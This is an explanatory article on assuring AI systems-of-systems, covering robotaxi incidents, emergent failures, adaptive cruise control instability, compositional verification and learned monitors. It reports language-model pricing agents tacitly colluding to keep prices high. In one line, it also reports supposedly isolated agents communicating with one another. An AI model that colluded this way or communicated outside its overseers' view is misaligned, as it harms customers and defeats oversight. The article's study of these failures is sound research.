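# Machine learning that checks machine learning in AI systems-of-systems: verification, validation and monitoring

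## What an AI system-of-systems is, and what it means to assure one

A system-of-systems is a set of systems that work independently, have separate owners who run and change them as they see fit, and together produce behaviour that none of them has alone. The internet and city traffic are examples. The idea developed in military engineering and has since spread to transport, health care and energy.

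Many of the parts are now learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include a network that finds pedestrians in camera images and a language model that reads a customer's email and issues a refund. When such components act on one another, and on systems that other organisations run, the whole can go wrong even though no single part has failed. Assuring the whole means gathering evidence that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers increasingly use additional learned components for some of this work, to test, monitor or overrule the first ones.

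Robotaxi services are one example. The American company Waymo had about 3,000 driverless cars in February 2026, with about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars drove more than four million miles a week among traffic lights, ambulances and rival robotaxis, none of which Waymo controls.

### Two tests of independence

Nearly every machine consists of smaller machines, so the phrase "system of systems" alone excludes almost nothing. A personal computer would qualify, because its disk drive, monitor and processor are systems too. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) therefore proposes two criteria, both of which must hold. Operational independence means that the parts can still do something useful for their own customers if someone takes the whole apart. Managerial independence means that separate organisations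 actually acquire the parts and keep running them for their own purposes, even while the parts contribute to the whole.

An air-defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres is a system-of-systems if its elements can and do operate alone. A single missile is not one, because its motor and sensor have no use apart from it. The network would not qualify either if one authority bought and ran everything and removed the duplication that lets a battery fight by itself. Size and distance do not matter, so a network aboard one ship can qualify while one spread over hundreds of square miles does not.

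Maier used the International Space Station to show the problems that arise when a system meets only one criterion. Several national agencies were developing the modules, so no single agency managed them all, but the modules could do very little on their own. The whole assembly needed one Russian component to stay in orbit, and the other partners had limited power to make sure it arrived.

Systems-of-systems often show emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that nobody foresaw from analysing the parts separately, but a system does not need it to count as a system-of-systems. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), lists emergent behaviour among five typical characteristics but treats the two kinds of independence as the distinguishing ones.

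Systems-of-systems also differ in how much control anyone has over the parts. Maier distinguished three types. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) lists a fourth, called "acknowledged". Most of the military programmes that the guide drew on were of this type.

| Type | Power over the parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for set purposes; the parts could operate alone but normally serve the centre | Most integrated air-defence networks |
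| Acknowledged | A manager has goals and money for the whole, but the parts keep their own owners and budgets and change only by agreement | Military programmes that link existing systems |
| Collaborative | The parts cooperate more or less voluntarily towards agreed purposes | The internet, whose standards body cannot enforce its standards |
| Virtual | There is no central manager and no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web; a national economy |

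Maier warned that builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will count on cooperation that nobody can order, and will choose the wrong means of securing it. In *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, Sommerville accepts the general scheme but objects that no organisation really has the authority that "directed" implies, and that "virtual" now suggests software. Sommerville would instead classify systems by governance, according to whether a single organisation sets the rules, a voluntary body sets them and its members agree to be bound, or there is no formal mechanism at all. For assurance, this version has the advantage of identifying who could order a change after a failure.

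A system-of-systems can exist without anyone having designed it. SEBoK describes "accidental" or "discovered" ones, which people recognise only when they become significant.

### Inside and outside the robotaxi

A robotaxi is one system by Maier's criteria, however many learned components it contains. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a chain of such components. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into objects and other descriptions of the scene. A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, deals with rare situations. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around, even if the lane is physically clear. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

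A separate onboard layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This layer is also AI-based, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and acts as a backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Perception, planning and checking are all parts of one company's product, and none serves a customer by itself.

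Traffic signals, by contrast, pass both tests. Public agencies run them for all road users, and they would keep working without robotaxis. An agency can retime a junction without consulting fleet operators, and a power cut can knock out the signals, as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 did.

Emergency services are equally independent, but in California they have some direct power over the cars. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local officials can close an area to driverless vehicles during an emergency, and operators must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. Operators must also answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.

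Engineers may also need to predict how other companies' fleets will behave. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares seven American operators of autonomous vehicles and finds that each sets its own rules for remote staff. Tesla's staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, whereas Waymo's give advice. Average one-way delays between car and staff range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so an engineer trying to predict what a rival's hesitating car will do lacks that figure.

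Remote staff are a borderline case. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explained that its agents do not watch the cars continuously. The car's software sends a question, an agent replies (for instance, with a path around an obstacle), and the software can reject the reply. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, where vendor companies oversee them under direct Waymo supervision. The agents therefore have partial managerial independence, but they have almost no operational independence, since their job does not exist without the cars.

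Remote agents can still cause harm even though they are only partly outside the system. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. This happened even though the car's software can refuse bad advice.

The service and its surroundings together come closest to the virtual type, although emergency officials have some command where they can order cars out. Maier placed a planned scheme for computerised road transport between the collaborative and virtual types for similar reasons: public agencies would run the traffic controls, travellers would make their own decisions, and nobody controlled the standards.

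Writers on AI often ignore this boundary and use "system-of-systems" both for one product with many models inside it and for many separate products that interact. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), requires only that there be more than one system. This looser usage obscures a practical difference in what a developer can control. Waymo can retrain perception and planning together and hold back a release until the pair passes its tests, but it can't do the same with a city's traffic signals or a competitor's software.

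### Components that get their specification from data

With conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement down to the code. "The car stops at red lights" becomes a requirement on the signal detector, then a design, then specific lines of code. Tests at each level are linked to the requirements they check. Engineers draw this process as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation up the right.

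A learned detector breaks this chain in the middle, because nobody writes down what a red light looks like through rain at dusk. Instead, developers collect pictures, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. No single number corresponds to the requirement. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples take the place of the written specification.

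That specification is always incomplete, because no team can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between known examples will get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way.

The loss function, the formula that scores errors during training, also encodes some of the requirement. If it penalizes all mistakes equally, mistaking a stop sign for a 50-mile-an-hour sign counts no more than a harmless error. Dstl uses this example to argue that developers overlook the link between requirements and loss functions.

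Examples can also specify something that nobody intended. The National Academies describe a classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. The learned rule can be wrong even when every label is correct. Developers also can't trace a failed test to a faulty line of code and fix it. They may have to guess whether more data, different data or another network would help.

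The National Academies propose to keep the V-model but change its contents. Developers would divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. They would state how much training data each component needs for each scenario and how that data must vary. A separate team would set its own data requirements for testing. An engineer could then trace a requirement to a data set, and the data set to a measured error rate.

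This is weaker than tracing it to code, because the error rate holds only for conditions that resemble the test data. The weakness is especially serious for unfamiliar objects, because nobody can check before deployment whether those in the test set represent the ones the car will meet.

### The terms of assurance

| Term | Meaning | In a robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Showing that a system meets its specification | Testers measure how often the car stops behind the line at a red light |
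| Validation | Showing that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real purpose | Reviewers ask whether "stop when unsure" is safe on a level crossing |
| Monitoring | Watching a component during operation and raising an alarm | Onboard software checks each trajectory that the planner proposes |
| Assurance case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | California DMV requires a "structured safety case" for hardware, software and operations |
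| Operational design domain | The conditions in which a system should work | Freeways only, by day, in good weather |

A car that stops exactly as its specification requires, but on railway tracks, passes verification because it meets the specification and fails validation because stopping there defeats its purpose.

Companies do not always use these terms this way. Waymo calls its onboard checker a "validation layer", but it is a monitor because it checks single trajectories during the drive. It can also block a trajectory, so it is a guard, the usual word for a monitor that can override what it monitors.

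Keeping a car inside its operational design domain is also a monitoring task, often done by a learned component. For example, a service limited to clear weather needs a way to detect fog. The National Academies point out that if it uses a trained vision model for this, the model will make errors, and the car may keep driving in conditions for which nobody has evidence. A learned monitor is a monitor that is a learned component or depends on one.

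Dstl describes assurance as a source of justified confidence, which is not a guarantee. It advises developers to look as hard for evidence against their system as for evidence in its favour. A team that finds no evidence against its system has probably not looked hard enough. The amount of evidence should grow with exposure, so thousands of cars on the road for years need far more than a handful on a short trial.

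### What happens when the systems meet

Dstl divided the assurance of systems-of-systems into two cases. In one, developers design autonomous systems to work alongside each other. Assuring them means exploring their combined behaviour, which gets exponentially harder as systems are added. Suppose testers distinguish 1,000 situations for each system. Two systems then have a million joint situations, and three have a billion. At one simulated test per second, testing a million situations takes less than twelve days, and testing a billion takes almost 32 years. Many of the combinations cannot occur or make no difference, but testers need grounds for leaving them out.

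In the other case the systems only share an environment, as two rival fleets of cars share a street. Unexpected results can emerge even when each system works well alone. In 2021 Dstl knew of no good way to decide where the fault for such a failure lies (legal fault is a separate question) or which system should change. A rule that every machine gives way to the others would not always be safe, because inaction can be as dangerous as interference. For example, two cars that each wait for the other can block an ambulance behind them.

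Experience with human drivers is only a partial guide to how autonomous systems will interact. Autonomous systems react faster than people, and Dstl considers them more predictable but less aware of their surroundings, so two of them will interact differently from a machine and a person. California has since required fleets to leave an area when emergency officials close it. The rule tells a fleet operator what to change in that case, but not what two operators should change when their cars obstruct each other in ordinary traffic.

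SEBoK explains why end-to-end testing of the whole, the obvious remedy, often doesn't happen. There may be no one with the authority or money to do it. The owners update their systems on different schedules, so a combination that passed last month may no longer exist. Often the whole can be measured well only with data gathered in operation, or with modelling and simulation. Both produce more material than people can review, which is one reason developers use learned checkers. Waymo reports that its Critic, a model that searches for undesirable driving, examines millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of simulated miles, so that engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases.

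## Emergent behaviour: when sound parts make a faulty whole

End-to-end testing matters because some failures appear only when the parts run together. Engineers call any such unforeseen behaviour emergent, but philosophers use the word more narrowly. The right response depends on which meaning applies.

### Weak emergence and emergent misbehaviour

A gas has a temperature, although no single atom in it does. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* uses this kind of example to introduce emergence, the idea that a complex system can have qualities that differ in kind from those of its components and need a different vocabulary to describe. Behaviour of the whole that follows straightforwardly from the parts is called "resultant".

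Behaviour is weakly emergent if someone can compute it from the parts, but only by simulating them. No accurate description of the system is then simpler than the system itself. (In strong emergence, a more disputed idea, the whole also affects its parts, and it is unclear whether anyone could compute its behaviour from them.) A safety engineer therefore has to simulate a weakly emergent system rather than use a formula, and the results cover only the conditions simulated.

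Rushby's main concern is emergent misbehaviour, by which he means failures that nobody predicted from the components, their interactions or the design. They can occur even when engineers have verified every property they set out to verify. Suppose A and B together satisfy property P, and A and C together satisfy property Q. With ∥ for "running together with" and ⊢ for "satisfies", the engineers have shown that

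A ∥ B ⊢ P and A ∥ C ⊢ Q.

Two parts that meet a requirement together may fail it when a third is added. For example, a car's planner and brakes may pass a test that brake commands arrive within 50 milliseconds, and the planner and data recorder may pass a test that the recorder saves everything the planner does. But if all three share one network, the recorder may fill it with data in a busy scene, and the brake commands arrive late. The planner and brakes have done nothing wrong, and the recorder has met its only requirement. Rushby cites this problem as the reason that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines. Assume-guarantee proofs, which state what each part relies on from the others, are one attempt to deal with it.

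A verified system can also fail because it lacks a property that nobody thought to require. This happens easily when the property makes sense only for the whole system. For example, avoiding collisions is an obvious goal for a car, but it is meaningless for a brake or a steering motor on its own.

Rushby attributes all these failures to ignorance. Engineers may not know every requirement they will come to care about, everything each component can do, or every way the components can interact. They prove properties of simplified models, and the interaction they miss is often one that the simplification removed.

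One could object that "emergent" then means only "not analysed", and Rushby largely agrees. He suspects that the term is "more glitter than substance" here and that most such failures are simply unexpected. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until a modeller adds the rule that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slow ones and have to brake. The jams are then resultant because they follow from the model.

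The objection to the word "emergent" is right. Calling a failure emergent in an accident report does not explain it, and investigators still have to identify the interaction that the analysis left out. The category is still useful for planning, because more testing of the planner, the brakes and the recorder one at a time would never have exposed the crowded network. Someone has to look for interactions as a separate task. Even a known interaction may be weakly emergent, and engineers then need simulation to find out when it becomes dangerous.

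### Component faults, cascades and common causes

Several other kinds of failure can look similar from outside, but they need different tests.

| Failure | What happens | Can a test of one part reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | One part breaks its own specification | Yes |
| Cascade | One part fails and makes others fail in turn | It can reveal the first failure, but not the spread |
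| Common-cause failure | Several parts fail together because they share a source of error | Yes, if the test includes the condition that triggers the error |
| Emergent behaviour | The combination goes wrong in a way that the analysis of the parts did not foresee | No |

The categories overlap, since a cascade is also emergent if nobody foresaw its path. Rushby's examples of emergent misbehaviour include large American power and telephone blackouts.

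Waymo's trouble on California's freeways is probably a common-cause failure. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later. The DMV also cited an incident in which a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective measures, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

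Each of the three cars that went wrong together would probably have done so alone. The simplest explanation is that copies of the same software met the same closure and made the same mistake. If so, testing one car in a realistic work zone could have revealed the error, and adding more cars only repeats it. The ban followed a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). A recall of that size suggests a problem in software that the whole fleet shares.

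This is an inference, since Sataua's report gives no technical cause. If the second and third cars treated the first as a sign that the lane was open, the event was partly a cascade, and a test with one car would have missed that part.

### Overload of a shared resource

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 is a better example of emergence. The power failure affected nearly a third of the city, where Waymo ran about 1,000 robotaxis. The cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it occasionally asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

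The event fits Rushby's pattern if A is the fleet, B the remote staff and C the traffic signals. The fleet and the staff normally satisfy P, that a car asking for help gets a prompt answer. The fleet and the signals satisfy Q, that a car can deal with a dark junction. P failed when hundreds of signals lost power at once, even though the cars' design allowed for signals losing power.

A hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a queue can form. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, 1,000 cars each ask once an hour, which produces about 17 requests a minute, and almost nobody waits for an agent. During a blackout, each car asks after every five minutes of driving, which would produce 200 requests a minute if answers were instant. Because the agents can answer only 140 a minute, it takes 1,000 ÷ 140, or about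 7.1 minutes, for every car to get one answer. Each car drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 2.1, up from 30 seconds on an ordinary day, even though the agents work as fast as before and every request is reasonable.

The system seems to have plenty of capacity below 140 requests a minute, so a small test gives little warning. This is consistent with Waymo's experience. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

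Stopped cars can also block one another, as in the pictures of robotaxis that Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculated that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected instead that the blackout had cut the cellular connection between the cars and the staff. That would be closer to an ordinary cascade, in which a power failure disables a network and the network failure disables the cars. Waymo's later account supports the backlog explanation, but it comes from the company itself and omits the number of requests and the length of the delays, and lost connections may also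 have contributed. Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the outage and the disabled lights.

The blackout also supports the objection that emergence is only a lack of analysis, because the interaction was foreseeable and some people outside the company had described it. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that this was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time.

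Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests and shorten the queue. It also removes some human checks, so the safety of those crossings depends more on the car's own decisions.

### Amplification along a chain

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set time gap behind the vehicle in front. If that vehicle slows by 6 miles an hour and the car behind it briefly slows by 6.6, passengers will hardly notice. But the next car back reacts to the larger slowdown, and the one after that reacts to an even larger one.

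If each car multiplies the disturbance by a gain g, n cars multiply it by gⁿ. With a gain of 1.1 and 20 cars, that is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, so the original 6 miles an hour becomes about 40. With a gain of 0.9, the disturbance shrinks to about an eighth over the same 20 cars. A line of cars is string stable if disturbances die out as they pass along it, and string unstable if they grow.

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They drove more than 1,200 miles with one car following another and fitted a mathematical model to each car's controller, whose code they could not see. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

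The researchers then lined up seven identical cars behind a leader driving at 50 miles an hour. When the leader slowed to 44, each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The last fell below 25, the minimum speed for its cruise control, which handed control back to the driver. The drop in speed had grown from 6 miles an hour to 25 over seven cars, which implies that each car amplified it by a factor of about 1.23 on average. The model fitted to pairs of cars had predicted that the drop would grow, but underestimated how much. In the simulation, the last car stayed fast enough to keep its cruise control on.

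The mathematics shows exactly where a test of one car stops being informative. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, set out the standard conditions. Let a, b and c measure how strongly a car's acceleration responds to the gap ahead, to its own speed and to the leader's speed. A single follower settles down behind a steady leader if a > 0 and b < 0. A long line of cars damps disturbances only if, in addition,

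b² − c² ≥ 2a.

In a simple model where drivers respond only to the gap and their own speed, the condition is that the time gap must be at least twice the car's relaxation time, which is roughly how long it takes to adjust its speed. A car with a relaxation time of one second and a gap of 1.5 seconds is therefore stable by itself but not in a line. The parameters Gunter and colleagues fitted to the car in their eight-vehicle test, at its shortest gap, also fail the condition. The left side is about 0.03 and the right side about 0.10, even before allowing for sensor delay.

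An engineer can predict this kind of behaviour with one line of algebra, so it is not weakly emergent. It also does not depend on learned components. It persisted because nobody required the product to keep traffic stable. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, manufacturers prioritised comfort and smooth driving, which made the controllers slow to respond.

Later tests have mostly agreed with those on the 2018 cars. The review concludes that commercial systems are still not string stable, although longer time gaps help. Gunter and colleagues cautioned that these systems might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, whereas Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that they often perform worse than people. Learned control can also help. In a 2023 field test with 100 vehicles, a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) improved traffic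 flow and reduced stop-and-go waves.

### Mutual adaptation

A cruise controller follows fixed rules, but learning systems can change their behaviour in response to one another. When online shops set prices by algorithm, for example, each seller's software tries prices, measures the profit and adjusts, while its competitor's software does the same.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which sellers set prices using Q-learning, an older method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action. Without exchanging messages, the algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which no seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price. When one seller cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a limited period and then gradually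 returned to high ones. The result held with different numbers of sellers, unequal costs or demand, and various forms of uncertainty.

Each algorithm earned a profit, as its owner wanted. The fault, high prices for customers, is a property of the market as a whole. An auditor who inspected one seller would find no instruction to collude and no message to a competitor.

Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, which led some economists to doubt that the problem would occur in practice. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used two separate copies of GPT-4, a model from 2023, to set prices for two competing sellers. Each copy was told to maximise long-run profit. In each of 300 rounds, it received past prices and its own sales and profits, then chose a new price. The researchers tested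 two versions of the instructions, 21 times each. One repeated the emphasis on profit, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

To look for a cause, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced a model's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices, so text about price wars was affecting its decisions and not just describing them. In a 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues found that the results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

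But high prices are not inevitable. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first paired seven conventional learning algorithms in all 28 combinations, including each with itself. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 markets were near the competitive price.

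With language models, the outcome depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. Models that received the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set one price every round could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the competing models all received a summary instead and only occasionally issued a set of probabilities for different prices. In some mixed markets, one model's high price served as an anchor, and the other model regularly undercut it but stayed well above cost.

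These markets come close to weak emergence in the strict sense. Bichler and colleagues point out that the theory of repeated games shows that many different price levels can persist, but does not predict which one a given pair of algorithms will reach. Researchers find that out by running the algorithms. Auditing the model and its instructions is not enough, because the same model can produce either outcome. The auditor also needs to know what information the model receives, how often it acts and which competitors it faces.

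### How errors spread among language-model agents

Companies increasingly divide a task among several language-model agents that can each use tools and act over many steps. An agent may catch another agent's mistake, or accept it and build on it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how the team's organisation affects this. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five forms of organisation and six sets of tasks, such as financial analysis, web research and software repair. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget.

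| Organisation | How it works | Trace-level error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs unchecked | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinating agent assigns work and checks the results | 4.4 | 46.3% |
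| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The figure of 17.2 is for trace-level amplification, which estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' steps. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised teams the ratio was 1.01. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, trace-level amplification by itself no longer had a statistically significant effect on success.

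The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that joining unchecked outputs made results worse, and that teams whose members checked one another avoided most of that loss. On average, these teams only matched a single agent, and they used between 3.6 and 6.2 times as many turns, depending on how the team was organised. Results also varied widely between tasks. Centralised teams completed 63.1% of the financial tasks, against 34.9% for a single agent, because several agents could research different aspects of a company at the same time. In a planning game where each step depended on the previous one, centralised teams scored 28.2%, against 56.8% for a single agent. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

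Errors can spread from agent to agent only when agents read one another's work. In independent teams, whose members exchange no messages, a mistake passes into the final output without spreading. According to *From Spark to Fire* (2026), collaborating agents can filter out errors that arise independently, but when they repeatedly reuse the same context, an early error can grow until the whole team agrees on it, which the paper calls a false consensus. A supervisor who treats agreement among the agents as confirmation would then accept the wrong answer with more confidence.

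As in the line of cars, whether an error grows depends on how each member responds to the disturbance it receives. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, used this idea to predict the behaviour of teams of agents. They measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, and separately modelled how the system assembled that input from other agents' messages. They then combined the measurements according to the team's structure. Across three base models from the Qwen family, six team designs and ten settings, the predicted ranking of error spread had an average correlation of 0.84 with the observed ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly.

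A good ranking can show which of two designs is more fragile, but not how often either will fail. Even so, the result is a step from emergent towards resultant behaviour in Rushby's sense, because part of what had looked like a property of the team now follows from measurements of its members and the connections between them. But the method requires a correct map of those connections. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

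## Composition: why evidence about the parts does not add up

Yu and colleagues could rank team designs from measurements of single agents only because they also knew how the agents were connected. Safety engineers want to go further and prove a property of the whole system from evidence about its parts. The alternative, testing the whole system in every state it can reach, is impractical because there are far too many states.

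Suppose a system has ten components, each with ten states that matter for safety. Testing the components one at a time takes 100 tests. Testing every pair takes 4,500, because there are 45 pairs with 100 combinations each. The whole system has ten billion joint states, and testing them all at one per second would take about 317 years.

Ten states is also very few for a component that receives camera images. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, a number with more than four million digits. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) uses this figure to explain why it breaks the proof into pieces.

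### How an assume-guarantee proof works

Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces the joint test with two separate checks. Take two parts, M₁ and M₂, and a property G that the whole should have:

1. M₁ guarantees G whenever an assumption A holds.
2. M₂ guarantees A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee G.

In Păsăreanu and colleagues' example, G is the requirement that a car stops within three seconds if the traffic light ahead is red. M₁ is the braking controller and the vehicle, and M₂ is a neural network that classifies camera images. Engineers first prove that the car stops within three seconds whenever the network's output is "red". They then have to show that the output is "red" whenever the light is red. If both hold, G holds too, and the engineers don't have to examine the joint states of the brakes and the network.

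The pair (A, G) is a contract. According to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a component fulfils its contract if A ⇒ G is true of it. A component therefore fulfils its contract whenever the assumption is false, whatever it does. If the network's contract assumes daylight, misreading a red light at night does not breach it. Two contracts (A, G) and (A′, G′) combine into one for the whole:

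- Assumption: (A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′)
- Guarantee: (G ∨ ¬A) ∧ (G′ ∨ ¬A′)

Under the guarantee, each part does what its contract specifies unless its own assumption fails. The assumption requires both A and A′, and its two extra terms apply only when a part breaks its contract, which a correct part never does. Anything that one part assumes and no other part supplies, such as daylight, remains an assumption of the whole system.

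### Assumptions that nobody can define

To prove the second premise, engineers need to define which images show a red light. Nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly those images, and such a formula would make the network unnecessary. The same difficulty arises with "the image contains a pedestrian".

Păsăreanu and colleagues get around this by proving properties only for certain regions of the input space. An algorithm groups inputs that lie close together and share a correct label. Each group has a centre c and a radius r. A verification tool then tries to prove that

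|x − c| < r ⇒ label(x) = label(c),

so that every input x in the region gets the same label, including inputs that nobody has tested. Regions that pass become part of the network's contract.

The researchers applied the method to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks take five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and choose one of five instructions, such as a strong right turn. Starting from 2,662,704 inputs with known answers, the researchers proved 177 input regions safe. The network never gives a wrong instruction in 125 of these regions, but the proofs for the other 52 rule out only particular wrong instructions. Such a partial guarantee can be enough. For example, a self-driving car can tolerate mistaking a green traffic light for yellow, but not a red one for green. The analysis also found inputs for which a network ordered a strong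 right turn when no turn was necessary.

These proofs show that the network is consistent within a region, but the claim that one label is correct throughout the region remains a hypothesis, based on how densely the known examples fill it. Inputs outside the regions have no guarantee. The proposed run-time guards would detect such inputs and trigger a fail-safe action. When the input is five numbers, a region can cover a useful range of distances and speeds. When the input is an image, a small region contains little more than one picture with slight noise added, and a picture of a different pedestrian in a different coat lies far outside it. A guard on a car's camera would therefore probably trigger most of the time.

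*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that contracts are not enough if the interface between components does not preserve the meanings they depend on. For example, a perception team may label a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, while the braking team assumes that "pedestrian" covers everyone on foot. Both components meet their contracts, but the car predicts that the person will move at cycling speed.

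### Leaving the network out of the proof

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids defining the images at all by working out which network outputs would keep the rest of the system safe. It studies TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

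The researchers first checked that the controller and the aircraft were safe with perfect estimates. They then let the estimates take any value and worked backwards from the unsafe states. This produced the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the network's outputs that guarantees safety.

The weakest assumption allows the network to make some errors. If the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right, the network may wrongly report that the aircraft is on the line or that it is pointing straight ahead, as long as the other estimate is correct. In either case, the controller still turns left, as it should.

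The aircraft's true position is not available in operation, so the researchers also derived a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. This assumption had 7 states on the coarsest grid of positions, compared with 99 for the model of controller and aircraft, and 301 on the finest, compared with 92,709. A monitor can check the assumption and stop the aircraft when the estimates violate it. Model checking confirmed that the monitored system stayed within both limits. But the probability that the monitor has stopped the aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although more slowly with a more accurate network. The guarantee also depends on the model, in which the aircraft starts from a known position and moves exactly as commanded, so a slippery taxiway could invalidate it.

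### Guarantees that hold only with some probability

For most learned components, engineers have only an error rate, but the rule still works with probabilities. If A holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and M₁ delivers G with probability at least 1 − ε when A holds, then G holds with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε). If ten parts each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, even if their failures are correlated. Engineers can combine error rates this way only if they measured each one under the conditions that the part meets inside the whole system.

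Measurements on TaxiNet show how easily that condition fails. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) counted the network's answers on 11,108 images and found that it recognised 95.7% of left headings but only 51.6% of right ones. They replaced the camera and network with a table of such frequencies and computed the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. Their analysis assumes that images in operation come from the same fixed mix as the test images.

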